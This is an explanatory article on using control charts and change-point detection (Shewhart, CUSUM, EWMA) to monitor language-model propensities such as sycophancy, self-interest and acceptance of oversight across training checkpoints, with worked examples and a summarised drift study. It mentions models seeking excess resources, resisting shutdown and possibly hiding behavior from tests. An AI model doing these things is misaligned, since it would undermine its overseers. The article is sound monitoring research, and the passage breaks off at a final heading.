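# Change-point detection and control charts for a model's behavioral tendencies across training checkpoints

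## What is measured at each checkpoint, and what counts as a change

Change-point detection is a branch of statistics for determining whether and when the distribution behind a sequence of measurements changed. The moment of change is called the change-point. One of the field's oldest tools is the control chart, a plot or running statistic with limits set from a period of normal operation. A value outside the limits raises an alarm. Factories use control charts to monitor production quality, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) lists power networks, internet traffic and epidemics among the other applications of change detection.

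Developers train language models over weeks and save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Testing each checkpoint for the same tendency, such as flattering the user or taking risks, gives a series of estimates in training order, called a propensity series. Every estimate is noisy, so the series moves even while the model's behavior stays the same. The problem is to tell noise from a real change, preferably while there is still time to intervene in the run.

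### Checkpoints and the stages of training

A language model's behavior depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts in many small steps called updates. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one point in training.

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on examples of good answers. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers and makes the better answer in each pair more likely; its best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers or actions, a scoring procedure grades them, and the updates make high-scoring ones more likely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) treats RL and DPO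 as alternative ways to carry out a single final stage, alignment, but many developers use both.

Developers now often add a mid-training phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, which uses more specialized data such as code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any intermediate phase, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning.

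Open releases allow outsiders to test a model at many points along this path. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues published all the intermediate checkpoints of their models with *Olmo 3* (2025). The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models did the same with *K2-Horizon* (2026), releasing 380 checkpoints from six models. Training can also branch, as it did for the largest of the six. After pretraining it on 15.1 trillion tokens and mid-training it on about 1.9 trillion, the team trained five separate RL experts from the same checkpoint, merged their parameters into one model, and then applied supervised fine-tuning. Part of the run therefore has five parallel series of checkpoints, and no training update produced the merged model. An analyst has to choose a path through these branches before drawing a chart.

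Test scores also depend on the training stage. A model trained only to continue web pages can't reliably answer questions in chat format, so a later jump in its score may show that it has learned the format rather than acquired the tendency. This jump can come before supervised fine-tuning begins, because some developers introduce chat or instruction data earlier. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into mid-training, and the K2 Team introduced material in its chat template at the same stage.

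### Propensities, as rates and as fitted parameters

A propensity is how often, or how strongly, a model shows a given behavior when the situation allows it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a system tends to do from what it can do, which is its capability. The battery covers 28 propensities, including risk aversion, the need for power, and answering as an expert without the necessary knowledge.

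Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, regard it as predictable from the data. It differs from weakened refusals, where the fine-tuned model only declines fewer harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the two as related but distinct failures, so the refusal rate is a poor measure of emergent misalignment.

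Most propensity measurements are rates. A tester gives the checkpoint *n* prompts that each give it an opportunity to show the behavior, and counts the *x* answers that do. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a prompt might state a mistaken opinion and ask for comment. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that such a rate depends on the mix of situations in the test and can reflect capability as well as propensity. The mix matters little when comparing checkpoints, as long as the prompts and grading stay the same. The influence of capability is a bigger problem here, because capability grows during training and can raise or lower the rate.

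The alternative is to assume a formula for how the model chooses and to estimate a number in it. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured risk aversion in this way. They asked twelve models to choose between two portfolios, for instance one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and one with 12% and 20%. They assumed that a model values a portfolio at

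V = μ − βR, with R = σ² + μ²,

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent, and β is the model's risk aversion. The log-odds of choosing one portfolio over the other equal κ times the difference in value, so κ expresses how sharply the choices respond to that difference. Models often favor an option for its position in the list, and Buchanan and Foster therefore presented each pair twice, with the labels swapped.

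In the example pair, R is 125 for the safer portfolio and 544 for the riskier one. The two have equal value when β is 7/419, or about 0.017. All twelve models had a β between 0.003 and 0.011, so under the formula they all lean toward the riskier portfolio here, even though all were risk averse.

A rate can change between checkpoints while a fitted parameter stays the same. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, Buchanan and Foster estimated risk aversion, β, at 0.009 and κ at 0.039, which implies that the model picks the riskier portfolio about 53% of the time. If a later checkpoint had the same β but a κ ten times as large, the share of risky choices would rise to 78% with no change in risk aversion. A developer should therefore track the share to monitor what the model does and β to monitor what it prefers.

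The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its random error, but for a fitted parameter it may not describe sampling noise. Buchanan and Foster could only sample answers from commercial models, so there the standard error has its usual meaning. From open models they read the internal scores of the two options directly, as a developer can at every checkpoint. Those scores are the same on each repetition, so the standard error reflects only how well the formula fits. In a fine-tuning experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B toward a β of 0.0001 and, separately, of 0.0045, and recovered 0.000087 (standard error 0.000003) and 0.004560 (standard error 0.000017). They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence interval, but on the printed figures each target is more than three standard errors from its estimate. A chart with limits at three standard errors would therefore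 flag both results, even though training came close to both targets.

### Why neighboring checkpoints mislead

For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent prompts, the binomial standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the error takes four times as many prompts. If 40 of 400 answers are sycophantic, the measured rate is 10%, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 13%.

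This figure is a minimum in practice. Groups of related prompts increase the error, which was more than three times larger in some evaluations that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) examined. The usual confidence intervals also rely on a normal approximation that fails on small samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it below a few hundred datapoints. Even with 400 prompts, the approximation is less reliable for rare behaviors, because a rate of 1% means that only four answers showed the behavior.

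Suppose a run has 69 checkpoints, as many as the K2 Team released for its 32-billion-parameter model, with a constant true sycophancy rate of 10% and fresh prompts at each checkpoint. Each measured rate has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the difference between two neighbors has a standard error of 2.1 points (1.5 × √2). About a third of neighboring pairs, some 22 of the 68, will differ by more than that, and a person looking at the plot will see several jumps that look like real changes. Published comparisons between models have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for evaluation statistics, warns that one model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models.

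Repeating an ordinary significance test at every checkpoint does not solve the problem, because a test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when nothing has changed. Across 68 pairs of neighboring checkpoints, that averages 3.4 false positives. If each checkpoint is instead compared with a baseline rate known exactly, the chance of at least one false positive after *k* checkpoints is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 64% after 20 checkpoints and 97% after 69.

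Comparing adjacent checkpoints also misses slow change. A rate that doubles from 10% to 20% over twenty checkpoints rises by about half a percentage point each time, which is less than a quarter of the standard error of the difference, so no single step stands out from the noise.

### Alarms, average run length and detection delay

The remedy is to judge the procedure over the whole run. Statisticians would call an alarm a stopping rule, meaning a rule for deciding at each checkpoint whether to stop, based only on the measurements made so far. For example, the rule could be to stop at the first checkpoint whose rate is below 5.5% or above 14.5%, which are three standard errors from a baseline of 10%. Stopping at the last checkpoint before the rate rises sharply would not qualify, because identifying that checkpoint requires later measurements.

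*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes alarms of this form for models already in use, where users' questions may change as well as the model. Testing training checkpoints is easier in one respect, because the tester can hold the questions fixed.

Two quantities describe how well a stopping rule performs. The average run length (ARL) is the expected number of checkpoints until a false alarm when nothing has changed. With normally distributed estimates and a known baseline, testing every checkpoint at the 5% level gives an ARL of 20, and setting limits at three standard errors gives an ARL of about 370. The detection delay is the number of checkpoints or training steps between a real change and its alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) averages this delay over the cases in which no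 false alarm came first.

Even with an ARL of 370, the three-standard-error rule has a 17% chance of a false alarm within 69 checkpoints under the same assumptions. Since a training run is finite, this probability is often more useful than the ARL. For a family of running statistics called e-detectors, Saha and Ramdas prove that the probability of a false alarm within *m* checkpoints is at most *m*/A, where A is the alarm threshold and also a lower bound on the ARL. A threshold of 1,380 therefore keeps the probability at or below 5% over 69 checkpoints.

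Wider limits reduce false alarms but delay detection. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data whose mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after observation 500, too little to see in a plot. A running sum of evidence with a threshold of 2 detected the shift 60 observations after it occurred. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but produced a false alarm at observation 112. These numbers come from a single simulated sequence and would differ in another.

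The general relation is a lower bound that Xie and colleagues take from earlier work. When false alarms are rare, the delay cannot fall much below log(ARL)/D, where the logarithm is natural and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence each observation carries about the change. For normal measurements that shift by *d* standard errors, D is d²/2. Applied to the constructed sycophancy series (10% at baseline, 400 prompts, standard error treated as constant), the bound gives these delays:

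| Lasting rise in the rate | In standard errors | Delay at ARL 370 | Delay at ARL 3,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2 | 3 checkpoints | 4 checkpoints |
| 1.5 points | 1 | 12 checkpoints | 16 checkpoints |
| 0.75 points | 0.5 | 47 checkpoints | 66 checkpoints |

The figures are rough at ARLs this low, but the pattern holds. Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by about one checkpoint when the shift is large and about 18 when it is small. Under any rule with few false alarms, a rise of 0.75 points could go undetected for most of a 69-checkpoint run. Using 1,600 prompts per checkpoint instead of 400 provides four times the evidence and cuts the delay to about a quarter.

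All of this concerns online detection, where measurements arrive during the run and the developer may pause it. In retrospective detection, the analyst starts from the finished series and looks for where the change happened. The analyst can use measurements from both sides of a suspected change-point and can use slower methods. If checkpoints were saved, the analyst can also retest the few that matter with more prompts.

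Checkpoint series differ in ways that affect the choice of method. A change may be abrupt, as when a new training stage begins, or so gradual that no single checkpoint can be called the change-point. A developer may follow one trait or dozens, and each added trait is another source of false alarms. Checkpoints are often unevenly spaced. In the training runs of *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), on the small open model OLMo 2, they came every 1,000 updates in mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, every 500 in preference optimization and every 200 steps in reinforcement learning. A delay of three checkpoints therefore means 3,000 updates in mid-training or supervised fine-tuning but 600 steps in reinforcement learning. Some series are also very short. The fine-tuning runs in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) lasted 40 steps with a checkpoint every five, which gives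 eight points, too few for a rule that needs a dozen checkpoints to react.

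## Measuring the noise first: a calibrated test for disposition drift

Alarm limits depend on the standard error, and the binomial formula gives only its minimum. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) therefore measured the noise of his test before using it to look for change. He calls a model's stable tendencies its disposition, and a change in them disposition drift. He tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. Llama answers directly, while Qwen can write out its reasoning before answering. Kaplan compared separately fine-tuned versions of each model, not checkpoints from one run, so his results concern how well a test can detect drift and provide little evidence about how drift develops during training.

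### Question stems and known doses

The test uses stems, which are questions written to reveal one tendency, and each stem comes in six paraphrases. Thirty stems (180 prompts) test self-interest, meaning whether the model takes more resources, access or influence than its task needs. Another thirty test oversight acceptance, meaning whether the model accepts that its operator may stop or modify it. A third set contains 35 single questions from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests.

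A separate language model, the classifier, sorts the replies into categories. For self-interest, a reply can seek the extra resource, decline it or hedge, and only declining counts as aligned. The aligned rate is the share of aligned replies. Drift is the fine-tuned model's aligned rate minus the reference model's, in percentage points, so it is negative when the fine-tuned model is less aligned.

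Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight after a preliminary run on seven tendencies. In that run, harmful fine-tuning lowered the aligned rate on self-interest by about 18 points but the overall rate by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. A developer who charts one average over many tendencies could miss such a change. Choosing the tendencies that moved most tends to exaggerate the effect, so Kaplan wrote new stems for the main experiments, where the drop was 12 points.

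To create drift of known strength, he fine-tuned the models on the same 6,000 medical questions for the same amount of training, but varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. He used the version trained only on correct advice as the reference, because harmless fine-tuning also changes behavior. With reasoning off, this version of Qwen had a refusal rate on harmful requests 31 percentage points lower than the unmodified model's. Using the unmodified model as the reference would have mixed that drop with the effect of the harmful advice.

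### The null test and the sources of noise

Every model answered every prompt twice with the same parameters and settings, so any measured difference between the two samples is noise. Kaplan calls this comparison the null test. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points. Across 40 model configurations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero twice, the number expected by chance. A developer can run the same check on training checkpoints by collecting a second set of answers, then use the measured noise to set the alarm limits. Limits based on an underestimate of the noise would produce too many false alarms.

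The null test does not cover differences between testing sessions. The unmodified Qwen's aligned rate varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Kaplan adapted his method from his earlier study of output quality, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026). In that study, he ran one model on two machines at temperature zero, which always selects the most likely next token, but small rounding differences still made the outputs diverge after a few hundred tokens. Developers test checkpoints days or weeks apart, so they should rerun a fixed reference model in every session.

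Within a session, randomness in the models' answers accounted for 73% to 96% of the variance in the self-interest comparisons, and the classifier's random error accounted for 2% to 16%. The rest came from real differences between models that varied from question to question. Even where the classifier's share was 16%, eliminating its random error would reduce the standard error by only 8% (1 − √0.84), whereas doubling the number of stems would reduce it by 29%.

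Kaplan reports precision as the smallest drift that a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. This equals 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% detection rate. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the aligned answer on self-interest about 95% of the time, which left little room for random variation, so the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points. It was 6.5 to 8 points for Qwen with reasoning off and about 8 to 11 for Llama. Detecting a 5-point drift in these noisier cases would take 50 to 140 stems instead of 30.

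Those figures are for a single comparison. On a chart with limits at three standard errors, the drift must reach 3.84 standard errors to have an 80% chance of triggering an alarm at a given checkpoint. For Qwen, this raises the detectable drift from 3.2 to 4.4 points with reasoning on and from 8 to 11 with reasoning off.

### Why the stem is the independent unit

Six paraphrases of a question are not six independent questions. A model that accepts extra server access under one wording will probably accept it under another, so each additional paraphrase adds less information than a new stem. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. Nugent and Kleinman (2021), in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, define it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups, which here are stems. With *m* replies per stem, the variance of the average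 is larger than for independent replies by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With six replies per stem and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. The 180 replies then carry as much information as 90 independent ones, and the standard error is 1.41 times the binomial figure. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. The following constructed example uses a ρ of 0.2 throughout:

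| Stems | Replies per stem | Total replies | Design effect | Equivalent independent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 180 | 2.0 | 90 |
| 30 | 12 | 360 | 3.2 | 113 |
| 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 12.8 | 141 |
| 300 | 6 | 1,800 | 2.0 | 900 |

At this correlation, replies to thirty stems can never provide more information than 150 independent replies, however many times the model answers each stem. Kaplan points out that one evaluation of emergent misalignment has only eight questions, so even thousands of replies to it provide little evidence about behavior on other questions.

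In Kaplan's self-interest comparisons, the design effect ranged from 0.9 to 3.0. Two samples of six paraphrases give 12 replies per stem, so a design effect of 3.0 implies a ρ of about 0.18. To account for the correlation, he drew 30 whole stems at random with replacement, recalculated the drift, and repeated this 10,000 times to get a confidence interval.

Having few groups can also distort a significance test. In simulations with no real effect, Nugent and Kleinman found that a common likelihood-ratio test gave too many false positives when the correlation exceeded 0.1, even with 40 groups of 50 observations. A t-test on the group averages kept the false-positive rate close to the intended 5%. The equivalent for a checkpoint comparison is to average the differences within each stem and test the 30 averages.

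### Paired comparison and the judge's bias

Kaplan compared two models' answers to the same prompt. Some questions tempt almost any model and others almost none, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes this shared variation. The variance of the difference between scores A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. If both scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Neighboring checkpoints share nearly all their training, so their scores should correlate strongly.

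Pairing also reduces the effect of clustering. If two checkpoints behave identically, the expected difference is zero on every stem, so the design effect should be close to 1. Kaplan's lowest value, 0.9, came from a comparison in which he detected no drift. The design effect was 1.3 to 3.0 where the models had drifted. Developers should still treat the stem as the unit, because training can change the answers to individual stems without changing the general tendency.

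*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. A training curve on fixed questions shows only prediction noise, so a clear rise may still be specific to those questions. In one example, two training runs started from the same checkpoint and took the same coding test. After pairing, the data noise was only about a sixth of the prediction noise. Averaging the answers over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors, although such averaging can delay an alarm on a live chart.

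Comparing two checkpoints cancels only part of the bias of the judge, the model that scores the answers. If the judge flags a share *s* of harmful answers and a share *f* of harmless ones, a true harmful rate of *p* is measured as f + (s − f)p. Subtracting one checkpoint's measured rate from the other's removes the added *f*, but the true difference is still multiplied by (s − f). When Kaplan checked his classifier for medical advice on answers of known quality, it flagged none of the correct ones and 77% of the harmful ones. With those error rates, a true rise of 10 points would appear as 7.7. The null test can't detect this shrinkage, because the measured difference between two samples of one model averages zero whatever *s* and *f* are.

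Kaplan argues that the judge can therefore be less capable than the model it rates, provided its biases stay the same. This argument is reasonable for detecting that a rate has changed, but weaker for measuring by how much. A judge that doesn't recognize a behavior will also miss any change in it.

A change in the judge's bias can look like drift. In the earlier study, Kaplan found that Claude Opus 5 rated answers 0.36 points lower on a seven-point scale than Claude Sonnet 5 did. He had set 0.3 points in advance as the smallest difference that would matter in practice, so a developer who switched between these judges during a run would see what looked like an important change even if the model had stayed the same. Developers who store every reply can rescore the whole series with a single judge. The bias can also shift when the model's answers change. Kaplan's drift classifier assigned a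 category even to replies based on a misreading of the question, and when he excluded those replies, three borderline results were no longer significant.

### Drift with reasoning on and off

Most surprisingly, the same fine-tuned Qwen parameters gave very different results depending on whether the model reasoned before answering. The table shows the drift in self-interest, in points, relative to the version trained only on correct advice. Kaplan did not train Llama at the two lower doses.

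| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Kaplan detected no drift until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the drift grew steadily with the share of harmful answers, as did readings from an activation monitor he ran on the same models. The medical answers followed a similar pattern. When all the training answers were harmful, the classifier flagged 54% of Qwen's answers to new medical questions with reasoning off and 7% with it on.

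When Kaplan reports "no change", he also states the largest drift still consistent with the data. His equivalence bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. At the 75% dose with reasoning on, the interval runs from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points. At the 25% dose with reasoning off, the bound is 9.2 points, so that result rules out very little. Kaplan used 5 points as a reference for a negligible change, but did not formally fix it before measuring. A bound also applies only to the setting tested. With reasoning off, the 75% dose model had drifted by 30 points.

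Part of the gap could be a ceiling effect, since reasoning raises the aligned rate of every version and leaves less room for differences. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of aligned to other answers, can be used to estimate the size of this effect because they stretch differences near 100%. At the 75% dose, the aligned rate with reasoning off fell from 87.8% to 57.4%. The same change in log-odds, starting from the 96.6% measured with reasoning on, would lower the rate by about 12 points. Kaplan measured a drop of 1.2 points, so the ceiling explains only part of the gap.

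He offers two other explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also allow the original safety training to take effect again. At the 75% dose, just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from 21 points to 5. In a separate run, meaningless filler of the same length reduced it less, from 23 points to 15, but that result is less certain.

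It is unclear how far this generalizes. Kaplan tested the reasoning setting on only one 9-billion-parameter model. He induced the drift deliberately and mostly used one training run per dose. His prompts were also rated 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests. The model drifted no less on the most test-like stems than on the others, which is some reassurance about accidental drift but none about a model that deliberately conceals its behavior.

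Reasoning can also make a model look less safe. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) compared four models from the older Qwen3 family on three safety tests, and all four had higher misalignment rates with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on HarmBench, the rate was 30.2% with reasoning on and 4.5% with it off. The paper tested only one version of each model, so its results do not show which setting would reveal drift sooner.

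A developer of a reasoning model should therefore chart each trait once with reasoning on and once with it off. The reasoning-off series is noisier but can carry a much stronger signal. At Kaplan's 75% dose, the drift was about 6.4 standard errors with reasoning off and 1.0 with it on. The reasoning-on series is still necessary because it shows how the model behaves in users' default configuration.

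The token limit for reasoning has to stay fixed within each series. Raising it from 0 to 256 tokens increased the aligned rate of the version trained on correct advice from 84% to 94%, which would look like a change in the model on a chart. Unanswered prompts need to be counted separately. With reasoning on, the same version used up its token limit at least once on 30% of the prompts. Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again, which may have hidden some drift, because replies that followed the longest reasoning appeared to show more of it.

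## Three control charts on one sycophancy rate

The sycophancy counts below are constructed, and the series is small enough to work through by hand. A developer tests every checkpoint on 400 fresh prompts. The true sycophancy rate is 10% through checkpoint 10 and 13% from checkpoint 11 onward, a rise of two standard errors. The last three columns are for charts explained later in the section.

| Checkpoint | Sycophantic answers | Rate (%) | CUSUM increment | CUSUM | EWMA (%) |
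|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 10.75 | −0.82 | 0 | 10.19 |
| 2 | 36 | 9.00 | −2.90 | 0 | 9.89 |
| 3 | 31 | 7.75 | −4.38 | 0 | 9.36 |
| 4 | 38 | 9.50 | −2.30 | 0 | 9.39 |
| 5 | 47 | 11.75 | +0.36 | 0.36 | 9.98 |
| 6 | 41 | 10.25 | −1.41 | 0 | 10.05 |
| 7 | 52 | 13.00 | +1.85 | 1.85 | 10.79 |
| 8 | 42 | 10.50 | −1.12 | 0.73 | 10.71 |
| 9 | 35 | 8.75 | −3.19 | 0 | 10.22 |
| 10 | 37 | 9.25 | −2.60 | 0 | 9.98 |
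| 11 | 50 | 12.50 | +1.25 | 1.25 | 10.61 |
| 12 | 57 | 14.25 | +3.33 | 4.58 | 11.52 |
| 13 | 46 | 11.50 | +0.07 | 4.65 | 11.52 |
| 14 | 55 | 13.75 | +2.73 | **7.38** | **12.07** |
| 15 | 60 | **15.00** | +4.22 | **11.60** | **12.81** |

Bold values are beyond the alarm limits. The change is hard to see in the raw rates. Checkpoint 7, from before the change, has a higher rate than checkpoints 11 and 13, from after it.

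### The Shewhart chart

Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart in 1924 and set out the method in a book in 1931. His chart compares each new measurement with fixed limits, usually three standard errors either side of the baseline. For a baseline rate p₀ and *n* prompts, the limits are

p₀ ± 3√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

which gives the familiar 5.5% and 14.5%, or 22 and 58 sycophantic answers. Statisticians call this version for proportions a p-chart. It raises its alarm at checkpoint 15, the fifth after the change.

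The ARL of about 370 for such limits assumes normally distributed measurements. This chart plots whole-number counts, so its ARL depends on whether a count exactly on a limit, 22 or 58, is treated as an alarm. The exact binomial ARL is about 280 if it is and about 460 if it isn't. In the latter case, four in five false alarms are on the high side because the binomial distribution is skewed at this rate. *A Study on the Laney p′ Control Chart* (2023) reports an ARL of 268 for a similar chart with a 4% baseline, and notes that on such charts a small change in the rate can make alarms rarer than they would be with no change. A developer should therefore compute the exact ARL before relying on 370.

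At a true rate of 13%, each checkpoint has a probability of about 0.19 of crossing the upper limit. The alarm comes on average at about the fifth checkpoint after the change (1/0.19), but in about one run in eight, the first ten checkpoints pass without an alarm.

The chart is slow because it tests each checkpoint separately. Consecutive rates of 12.5%, 14.25%, 11.5% and 13.75% are good evidence of a rise, yet none crosses the limit. Xie and colleagues call this information loss. They also cite a result that, among rules with the same false-alarm rate, this chart has the highest probability of detecting a change at the moment it occurs.

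### The CUSUM chart

E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954. It adds up the evidence from successive checkpoints. The evidence comes from the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed count is under the changed rate p₁ and under the baseline rate p₀. The probability of *x* sycophantic answers out of *n* is

C(n, x) pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ,

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose *x* answers from *n*. This factor is the same for both rates and cancels in the ratio. Taking the logarithm leaves the increment for one checkpoint:

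ℓ = x ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − x) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

With p₀ = 0.10 and p₁ = 0.13, each sycophantic answer adds 0.262 and each non-sycophantic answer subtracts 0.034. For 400 answers, x of them sycophantic, the total is ℓ = 0.296x − 13.56. The average count is 40 before the change, which gives an increment of −1.71, and 52 afterward, which gives +1.85.

The running sum is

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ), starting from W₀ = 0.

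Without the reset to zero, ten unchanged checkpoints would bring the sum to about −17, and later evidence of a change would have to offset that deficit before it could trigger an alarm. The reset keeps the sum from falling below zero, so its distance from an alarm is never more than the threshold.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) treats the CUSUM as an e-detector, so a threshold of ln(400), or 5.99, on this logarithmic scale guarantees an ARL of at least 400 checkpoints. The guarantee is conservative, since the actual ARL here is roughly 2,000 by a standard approximation. In the table, the sum rises briefly at checkpoint 7, returns to zero by checkpoint 9 and passes the threshold at checkpoint 14.

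Dividing the threshold by the average gain gives a delay of 5.99/1.85, or 3.2 checkpoints. The actual average delay is a little under four, because the sum moves in whole steps and usually overshoots. The chart also estimates when the change occurred. The sum was last at zero at checkpoint 10, so the most likely first changed checkpoint is 11, which is correct here. In other runs, this estimate can easily be off by a few checkpoints.

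Page did not prove that CUSUM was the best method available when he developed it. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), he judged it by the average time to a false alarm and the average time to detection when the change is present from the start. In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, Lorden (1971) instead considered the worst case, in which the change comes at the least favorable time after the least favorable measurements. He showed that when false alarms are rare, no rule with the same ARL has a substantially shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. Later work, which Xie and colleagues summarize, proved that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard.

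Those proofs assume independent measurements and known rates before and after the change. A developer rarely knows the rate after the change, so has to choose a p₁ to look for. In the example, the increment is positive on average only when the true rate exceeds 11.4%. A lasting rise to 11% gives an average increment of −0.52, so this chart would take a long time to detect it. Setting p₁ to 11.5% makes the chart more sensitive to small rises. By the simple division used above, it would detect a rise to 11.5% in about 12 checkpoints and a rise to 13% in 4.2 instead of 3.2. Choosing a p₁ near the smallest rise that matters therefore delays the detection of larger rises only slightly. Detecting a fall requires a second running sum, with p₁ below the baseline.

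### The EWMA chart

S. W. Roberts proposed the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, for control charts in 1959. Each new value is a weighted average of the latest rate, p̂ₜ, and the previous EWMA:

Zₜ = λp̂ₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁, starting from Z₀ = p₀.

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.25, the latest checkpoint has a weight of 25%, the one before it 19%, and the one before that 14%. At λ = 1, the chart uses only the latest checkpoint, which makes it a Shewhart chart.

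Averaging reduces the noise, so the limits can be narrower. If σ is the standard error of one checkpoint's rate, the limits are

p₀ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ]).

The term in square brackets approaches 1 after a few checkpoints, and many users leave it out. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated that λ = 0.25 and L = 3 give an ARL of 500 for normal measurements. These values put the limits at 8.3% and 11.7% in the constructed series. The EWMA reaches 12.07% at checkpoint 14, when the CUSUM also raises its alarm.

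Lucas and Saccucci found that EWMA and CUSUM charts have similar average run lengths (ARLs). The EWMA is easier to explain to people who don't use statistics every day, because its value is a percentage and can serve as a smoothed estimate of the current rate. The CUSUM is more directly connected to the likelihood ratio, and its threshold comes with a guaranteed ARL.

### Which chart suits which change

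Lucas and Saccucci compared weights at the same ARL of 500. The table converts their results to the sycophancy example, where one standard error is 1.5 percentage points. Each entry is the average number of checkpoints to an alarm, including the checkpoint that triggers it.

| Lasting rise | Shewhart (λ = 1) | EWMA, λ = 0.25 | EWMA, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 points | 201 | 48.2 | 28.8 |
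| 1.5 points | 54.6 | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| 3 points | 7.3 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 6 points | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The Shewhart delay for a 3-point rise is longer than the five checkpoints calculated earlier because an ARL of 500 requires slightly wider limits, at 3.09 standard errors. The table also assumes a constant standard error, although the standard error of a proportion grows from 1.50 points at 10% to 1.68 points at 13%.

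A Shewhart chart is best for a large, abrupt change, such as one a new stage of training might cause. An EWMA with λ near 0.25, or a CUSUM tuned to the smallest important rise, detects the large change about half a checkpoint later but detects a small, lasting change dozens of checkpoints sooner. Lucas and Saccucci also evaluated a combined scheme that runs a Shewhart chart and an EWMA together to cover both cases. The Shewhart limits in such a scheme need to be wider than usual because each chart adds its own false alarms.

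Charts with memory are also better at detecting gradual changes, but the size of their advantage depends on how fast the rate changes. In the earlier example, where the rate climbs from 10% by half a point per checkpoint, all three charts would detect the rise because they compare each checkpoint with a fixed baseline. The choice of chart hardly matters at this speed. The expected value of the EWMA with λ = 0.25 is above its limit by the sixth checkpoint of the climb, and the Shewhart chart has a slightly better than even chance of an alarm by the seventh. If the climb is several times slower, the true rate spends a long time in the range where the Shewhart chart performs poorly, and a smaller λ or a p₁ closer to the baseline is worth using despite its drawbacks.

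The standard *Control charts* describes the EWMA as especially worthwhile when production is slow, testing is expensive and safety is at stake. All three conditions apply to a large training run. The main weakness of a small λ is that the EWMA begins at the baseline and moves away from it slowly. Lucas and Saccucci therefore tested a head start, in which one EWMA begins halfway to the upper limit and another halfway to the lower one. In their example of a process that was off target from the beginning, the alarm came at the third observation instead of the sixth. A developer could use a head start for the first checkpoints of a new training stage, where a change is most likely.

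### When the noise exceeds the binomial formula

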